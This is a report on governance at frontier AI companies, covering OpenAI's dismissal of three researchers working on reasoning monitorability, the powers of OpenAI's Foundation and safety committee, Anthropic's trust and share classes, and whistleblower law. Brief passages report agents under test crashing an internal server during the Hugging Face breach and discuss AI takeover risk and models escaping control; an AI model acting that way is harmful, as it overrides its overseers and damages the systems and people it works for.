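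Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to preserve "monitorability". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read or remove it. The three write that Balesni discussed the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside the company. ABC News reported that Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

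The public facts do not establish his interpretation. The researchers and OpenAI's management seem to have agreed on a good deal. In the letter, they quote Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, as calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". If OpenAI had wanted to remove people for this concern, it would have had reason to remove him first. But management can share a researcher's concern and still object when the researcher discusses it with competitors, especially if an agreement might slow the company's next model.

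Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, and Sutskever had used a disappearing email in 2023 because he feared a leak. Using the setting could suggest that the three had something to hide, but it also means they may be unable to produce the messages that would clear them.

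The researchers were also suspected of leaking to the press. On 1 September The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model, and the security worries it had raised. The researchers deny leaking the story and say it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is a reasonable argument, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt them. The researchers also mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo" and say nobody at OpenAI asked them about it before the dismissals.

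The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation and gave the handling of information as its reason, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. OpenAI may well have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets, but it could still name the rules. The researchers have already discussed several of the allegations themselves, which weakens any argument that OpenAI is staying silent to protect their privacy. As with the directors' 2023 announcement about Altman, the public has an accusation of lost trust and very few details.

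The researchers lost their jobs and probably some unvested shares. A finding that they mishandled secrets could also make it hard for them to work at another AI company, so they have a strong personal interest in being believed. In the letter, however, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve monitorability, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and did not ask for their jobs back. They particularly feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI had an interest in discouraging leaks after an embarrassing summer, and possibly in discouraging staff from being too open with an evaluator that was investigating it.

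As an outside evaluator, METR depended on the company it was examining. OpenAI invited METR in, decided what it could see, and employed the person who answered its questions. On 12 September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Such access would make an evaluator less reliant on any one member of staff, but OpenAI could still withdraw it.

After losing their jobs, the three researchers sent their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee, so they were in effect appealing to directors. They ended it with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line employees had posted in November 2023 to demand Altman's return. Nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave then, a threat the three researchers could not make. They did note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on "pacing"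 AI development, a term they credit Wang with coining.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman asking what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information, and to continue a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives had reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply, but as members of the minority party they could not compel it to.

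## The boards rebuilt since 2023, and who could now remove a chief executive

In October 2026, the three dismissed researchers appealed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which did not exist when the directors dismissed Altman. Since Altman's dismissal, OpenAI has replaced most of its board and changed its legal form. Anthropic has sold shares to the public under rules that split power between its founders and a trust. At both companies, directors who do not work for the chief executive could still vote to dismiss him, but they would need different allies and face different obstacles.

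### OpenAI's restructuring and the agreement with California

OpenAI originally proposed that its nonprofit stop overseeing the commercial business. It gave up that plan in 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That October, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and holds 26 percent of the company, as Stokel-Walker notes.

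The Foundation controls the commercial company through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint every director of the company for as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and it can also remove directors. The agreement does not call the removal power "sole", so other stockholders might also be able to vote a director out, but they could not choose the replacement.

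The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote for directors. Investors therefore cannot take over the board unless the Foundation lets them. It could do so by giving up its special shares, which the agreement leaves to the Foundation's own directors to decide.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a deal and charge the Foundation for them. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the agreement, which neither side can end alone. The notice requirement does not cover dismissing a chief executive, so the directors could do that without telling California first. Delaware asked for advance notice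 of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing much of a board but probably not dismissing one officer.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the balancing that Delaware's statute requires, and it addresses much of the Not For Private Gain campaign's objection to the conversion. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

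OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", and the definition could affect what directors may legally consider when deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Suppose they concluded that he had misreported safety reviews to them. They would have to weigh any loss in the company's value from dismissing him if they treated this as a management matter, but ignore it if they treated this as a safety matter. The old argument about whether Altman's candour was a safety issue would then have legal consequences.

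### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It is now a committee of the Foundation, and Altman no longer sits on it. Under the California agreement, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

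OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still gives the chief executive the first decision on a release, but the committee can then overrule him. If the committee does not hear about a problem in time, his decision stands. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the document still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

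Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee, so the delays may have been minor. His testimony is still the best public evidence that directors at a frontier developer have delayed products for safety reasons.

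The Hugging Face breach was a harder case, because the damage came from models that OpenAI was still testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have demanded changes to the tests, but only if it knew what was happening. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee.

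Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and its committees, and to receive everything its directors receive. But if a chief executive leaves something out of the directors' papers, Kolter will not learn of it from those papers either.

The company must lend the Foundation staff and technology without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to make its own inquiries, by giving the committee a few full-time investigators. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had done so, although it had hired grantmaking staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company is the part that "ensures safety". That description is surprising because the Foundation can halt the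 company's products, though he was answering a question about who does safety research.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the commercial board, which makes the Foundation's power to dismiss commercial directors much less useful. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, made this objection in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, when Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards. If a majority of directors has just backed the chief executive on the commercial board, they are unlikely to use their Foundation seats to dismiss themselves for that decision.

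Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The California agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Customers have reasons to want safe products, but also to want new ones released on time.

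In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He was one of the four safety specialists the board had considered but failed to appoint in 2023. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He has a vote on the Foundation's board, sits on the Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He kept his government post but recuses himself there from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

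OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have at least one director besides Kolter serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of this condition. California's version requires a "current" director to serve only on that board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so a strict reader could argue that an existing director still had to leave the commercial board.

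In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by mid-November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10 percent. "I think they should stop that right now," Christiano said of AI companies' work on algorithms.

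Toner's academic paper of October 2023 was far milder than Christiano's criticism, yet Altman tried to remove her from the board over it. OpenAI appointed Christiano knowing roughly what he thought, and the Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This suggests OpenAI now tolerates more open criticism from a director than it did in 2023. But Christiano has no vote on the board that employs Altman, so the appointment gives him little power.

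### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, the company divided its stock into five classes, and most of them exist to settle who votes on what:

| Class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
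| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, including elections for the other three directors |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9 percent of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one |

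*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust and the founders control different votes. The founders can win any general shareholder vote, but that gives them only three board seats. They have given two of those seats to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, who chairs the board.

A majority of the founders directs how Class F votes. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the public. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Class F disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

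The trust has five seats for trustees who own no Anthropic stock. In October 2026, four of them were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If no other rules apply, three trustees could end a fourth's tenure by declining to re-elect that person.

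Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the design "a gamble of sorts" on their character. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But his move shows that a trustee who owns no shares can still have a personal interest, because one who might like to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders.

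Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The trustees' careers support this view, as do those of the directors the trust has appointed: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan knows a lot about regulators and trials from running a drug company, but neither man could easily tell whether Anthropic's researchers had tested a model properly.

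Popular AI, citing the prospectus, notes that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. According to a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can block important decisions. Both can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust's directors could object.

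Much of this depends on documents that Anthropic had not released by mid-October 2026. They include the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, and a voting agreement that the trust has apparently joined and that could oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. loops thought Anthropic might publish both during the listing. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many trustees must agree to replace a director, or whether anyone can dismiss a trustee.

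It is also unclear how easily the trust could be abolished. Before the listing, the company's charter barred anyone from converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. loops guessed that the trust agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but less protected from the people it is meant to check.

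### Removing the chief executive, vote by vote

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the commercial board | Four of seven directors |
| Replace directors who refuse | A majority of the Foundation's board | The trustees, for four seats |
| Replace the people who replace directors | The Foundation's own directors, if its old bylaws still apply | The trustees themselves, when terms end |

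The simplest way to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive is a vote of the commercial board, on which he sits. If most of its members refuse, the Foundation's board can replace some of them, and the new board could then dismiss him. Altman also sits on the Foundation's board, so he would probably get notice of any formal meeting there.

Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board. If both favoured removal, a vote of that board would need one fewer of the shared directors than a vote of the commercial board, however many directors the boards share. Suppose nine people sit on both boards. A majority of the commercial board would be five. The Foundation's board would have eleven members and a majority of six, so Kolter and Christiano would need only four of the nine to join them.

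The four would still be outvoted five to four on the commercial board, so the Foundation would first have to remove two of their opponents to give them a four-to-three majority. This would be hard to do quietly, and the opponents would also sit on the Foundation's board. If the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017 still apply, whichever side first gathered six votes could expel the other, much as in 2023.

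Anthropic's board could vote out its chief executive more easily than OpenAI's could in 2023. The four directors chosen by the trust are a majority of the board, so they could dismiss Dario Amodei without the vote of any founder or executive. OpenAI's three independent directors were not a majority and could not act until Sutskever joined them. If Anthropic's four hesitated, the trustees could replace them with directors willing to dismiss him.

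This works only if the trust fills its seats. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported in October that his seat was still empty. With only three trust directors, a motion could fail on a three-to-three vote if the founders' side filled its own seats and voted together. The trustees can fix this at any time by appointing a fourth director, so it is odd that they left the seat empty for months before the largest change in the company's history.

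Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether this rule survived, because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering, and neither Lichtenberg nor Reuters mentions a tie-break in reporting on the prospectus. Amodei would be unlikely to need the rule to keep his job, because a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway. If his conflict of interest also obliged him to abstain, the three trust directors would win three votes to two. The rule would matter more for something like a disputed release, which he could approve with half the board against him.

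Amodei would keep considerable power if the board dismissed him. The founders elect his board seat, so he could remain a director. He might also keep his say over the founders' 50.1 percent. A founder can lose that say by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. A board that had only lost confidence in him might not have cause. Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 even though the directors had removed him from both the job and the board on the same day.

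Neither company's rules stop employees from leaving together. Some of what made the exit threat effective at OpenAI would be harder to repeat at Anthropic. Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. If employees held 5 percent of that, a figure chosen only for illustration, a rival that wanted to match their shares would need $75 billion, about three times the estimate for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Employees of a listed company also do not depend on one investor to complete a private share sale, whereas OpenAI's employees depended on Thrive.

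But employees who can sell their shares on the stock market can also afford to resign, and they could do serious damage even if they left for different places. The founders have more to lose by leaving. If five of the seven resigned in protest, they would lose control of general votes after 90 days, when their special share lapsed. They could do better by staying and, if Mowshowitz is right, asking the employees to help them overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees might then be able to help reverse a board decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to destroy the company to do so in 2023.

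Investors could not vote to save or remove the chief executive at either company. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. They could still sell their shares if they objected to a removal, and the price would fall publicly while the directors were explaining their decision. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its directors could not ignore a loss of customers or new funding. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power over directors, and the committee its power over releases, after a listing.

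### Companies whose founders control the votes

Elsewhere, a board intervention against the founder's wishes is close to impossible. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace any directors who dismiss him. Reuters notes that Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which now owns his AI business.

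At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders control the votes but neither is chief executive, so they could support a board that dismissed the chief executive. Nothing obliges them to do so for safety reasons. Anthropic's founders also have a voting majority, but they cannot use it to choose most of the board.

### Whether the new designs fix the faults of 2023

The only practical way for the directors of 2023 to act on their worries was to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's committee can now delay a model without dismissing anyone. A few weeks' delay does not threaten anyone's shares, so employees have little reason to revolt and investors have little reason to organise them. This fits Kolter's account of two delays that met no resistance. The new arrangement is better for dangers that come from a particular product.

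Anthropic's design addresses a different weakness, which is that OpenAI's directors had nobody to vouch for their decision once Murati declined to. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei, the trustees, who include Bernanke, could tell employees that they had examined the reasons and agreed, with no money at stake. That might not persuade everyone, and the trustees would have to know the reasons beforehand, which would increase the risk of a leak.

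Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen thinks OpenAI's arrangement changes little. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". This was too sweeping, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier. But that attempt failed, which somewhat supports his main point. The delays Kolter described were small compared with dismissing a chief executive. The board has not yet had to choose between its mission and something Altman and the investors badly wanted.

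A power to halt releases also doesn't help directors who cannot believe their chief executive. They would still have to decide whether to keep him, on much the same evidence as in 2023: some documents, the accounts of a few unhappy executives and his own denials. OpenAI's committee is better able to judge technical claims now that Christiano has joined it, but its members are still part-time directors with no known staff, and they could easily miss something that management did not mention.

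At Anthropic, it is less clear who can stop a product. Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board over a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's directors must also balance safety against stockholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors must set aside when they decide on safety.

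OpenAI's directors have a much clearer power to stop a model, while Anthropic's could dismiss a chief executive with fewer votes from people close to him. For most safety worries, the power to stop a model is probably more useful, because directors can use it early and more than once. If the worry is the chief executive himself, Anthropic's trust would be better placed than OpenAI's Foundation, provided that the trust's seats are full and its unpublished agreements contain no unexpected limits on its power.

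### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

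The delay was a change of position, or at least of emphasis. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, filed five weeks earlier, Anthropic did not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The new shareholders could not vote against the delay, as the founders had intended when they designed their special share. The delay is fairly good evidence that founder control can give a company at least six weeks to work on safety.

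The delay is much weaker evidence about the board. Chief executives often announce decisions that directors requested or approved, so Amodei's name on the essay does not prove that the delay was his idea. But he argued for it publicly and seems to have wanted it. A board is a check on a chief executive only when it can make him do something he would rather not do, and this delay did not require that. Better evidence would show whether Narasimhan and Liddell's committee had asked for the delay, or whether the board could have imposed it if Amodei had wanted to start training in November.

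## What interventions do to trust inside a company

OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's board, but both depend on people inside the company to tell them when something is wrong. A contested intervention can make those people less willing to speak up. It can also damage directors' trust in what executives report, staff's trust that they can raise concerns safely, and outsiders' trust in the company's safety claims.

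One of these three kinds of trust can grow while another weakens. After Altman returned to OpenAI, Taylor and Summers described him as highly forthcoming, while Toner said many employees had been afraid to oppose him.

### How a failed removal can lead to silence

Directors who discover that a chief executive has misinformed them usually check his later reports more carefully. At OpenAI, most of the directors with that experience left the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Their successors initially trusted him more, and outsiders can't tell whether that trust was justified because OpenAI never published WilmerHale's detailed findings.

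Directors need to hear from other executives to check what a chief executive tells them. Sutskever and Murati spoke to OpenAI's directors in 2023, and both had left the company by the end of 2024. Lawyers later questioned them under oath about their private messages and complaints. There is no good evidence that OpenAI forced either of them out, but an executive thinking of documenting a complaint today knows that the last attempt failed and that the documents ended up in court.

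Other employees face a similar choice. They are more likely to speak up if they think directors will act, and less likely if they think the person they are complaining about will find out and stay in charge. A failed removal gives them reason to be more pessimistic about both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employees know someone skipped a safety review, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of telling a director. The board then has an 89 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them and a 62 percent chance of hearing from at least two. If a failed removal cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, those figures fall to 40 percent and 9 percent. The chance of corroboration falls by a much larger proportion than the chance of any warning, which would be a serious loss because the directors of 2023 were already relying heavily on Murati. Real employees also influence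 one another, so several may speak up after one complains, or a whole team may go silent after a dismissal.

Directors can also learn to keep quiet. Three of the four who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and a later director might decide never to challenge a chief executive without overwhelming proof. Staff who then see the board do nothing have even less reason to approach it. Christiano's public criticism of the AI industry, including OpenAI, suggests that not all of OpenAI's directors have learned this lesson.

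A successful removal could also have made people more guarded. If the directors had kept Altman out, managers might have worried that colleagues were saving screenshots of their conversations for the board, and put less in writing.

Some evidence suggests that staff are afraid to speak. For example, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 feared that their former colleagues would stop raising concerns. But some staff have spoken up. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, and 394 signed the petition on pacing AI development. At Anthropic, two current employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon when he resigned, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

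A survey would be better evidence than a handful of incidents. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has invited staff at six developers to take an anonymous survey. It has promised a report but says it will not compare companies, so the results are unlikely to show whether OpenAI's staff are more fearful than staff at the other developers.

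### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke their promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

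Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and said he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI never used the power, but that is not very reassuring, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out.

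On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promises not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and for a time AIWI listed it as the only AI company to have done so.

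The agreements seem to have predated Altman's removal, but they make its effects on trust harder to judge. Few former employees criticised OpenAI publicly in the months after Altman came back, which could mean that the rest trusted its leaders or wanted to keep their equity.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Most had worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter (SiliconANGLE, *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks*, 2024).

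The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also argued, in a passage quoted by the legal research organisation LawAI, that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these laws focus on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

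Only thirteen people signed the letter, too few to show what most staff thought. The letter mattered more for its legal argument, which lawmakers in California and Washington later took up.

### Retention, growth and pay

Employees who no longer trust their leaders can leave, so retention figures might show whether the removal did lasting damage. Fortune (2025) reported retention of 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI, based on data from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way.

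We can learn little about the removal from these figures. They are the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Someone hired in January 2021 reached the two-year mark ten months before the directors dismissed Altman. Meta's rate was 64 percent, lower than OpenAI's, though no board had tried to remove Zuckerberg. Almost eleven engineers left DeepMind for Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, a higher ratio than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's appeal probably explains much of the movement.

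Later figures have a similar problem. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the data company Zeki's analysis of research and engineering staff. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, Anthropic 22 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026, although it had no public fight over its chief executive. Current and former staff blamed rivals' pay, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race.

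The ratio also makes fast-growing companies look better at keeping engineers than they are. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 engineers and lose 10. One doubles in size, so it must hire 110 engineers, or 11 for each engineer who left. The other grows by 10 percent and hires 20, or 2 for each engineer who left. The first company's ratio is far higher, even though engineers were equally likely to leave either company.

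Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 percent a year since 2022. At that rate, even if nobody had left, the staff of November 2023 would have made up about 13 percent of the total three years later. Most of OpenAI's researchers and engineers therefore probably know about Altman's removal only from colleagues and the news.

Growth can weaken trust even without a board dispute, because new employees at a larger company are less likely to know a director or senior safety researcher personally. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that frontier AI companies were becoming more like large technology companies in structure.

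The best way to isolate the removal's effect on departures would be to compare the change in OpenAI's annual departure rate after November 2023 with the change at its rivals. If the rate had risen from 10 to 18 percent at OpenAI and from 10 to 15 percent elsewhere, the removal could plausibly account for about 3 points of OpenAI's 8-point rise. SignalFire and Zeki have not published figures for OpenAI that would allow this comparison.

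### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders rarely see how a developer tests its models, so they rely partly on insiders to object if something is wrong. This works only if insiders are free to speak. When former employees can lose millions of dollars by criticising a company, their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Outsiders learn from a contested removal that directors distrusted the chief executive, but without the details they can't tell which side to believe. A person who thinks Altman misled OpenAI's board will doubt the company's safety claims, while someone who thinks the directors panicked may doubt that the board can check those claims.

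More recent criticism has focused more on incidents than on Altman's removal. On 16 September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition complained of products that endangered users and a lack of openness about models escaping control. These groups were campaigning for binding rules, so their letter does not measure public opinion.

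David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems guarantees periodic failures, which grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, making him one of its longest-serving employees, and had seen both Altman's removal and the company's growth afterwards. But the failures he described could have happened even if the board had never removed Altman.

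### Legal protection for staff who report AI risks

California has the first law written for this problem, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. By June 2026, the bill had not moved past referral to a committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

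| | California law | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of law; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
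| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power over the matter | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power over the matter |
| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only dangers involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI also considers it unclear which employees count as responsible for critical safety incidents. They might include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team.

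The law doesn't protect some of the people best placed to notice a problem. Amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. Outside evaluators have no protection either. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, although an employee who sues could win much more.

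The part of the law most relevant to boards is its reporting channel. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let covered employees report serious dangers anonymously and must update them every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though according to the text on FindLaw, it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. In 2023, Sutskever had to rely on a disappearing email to keep his memo from Altman.

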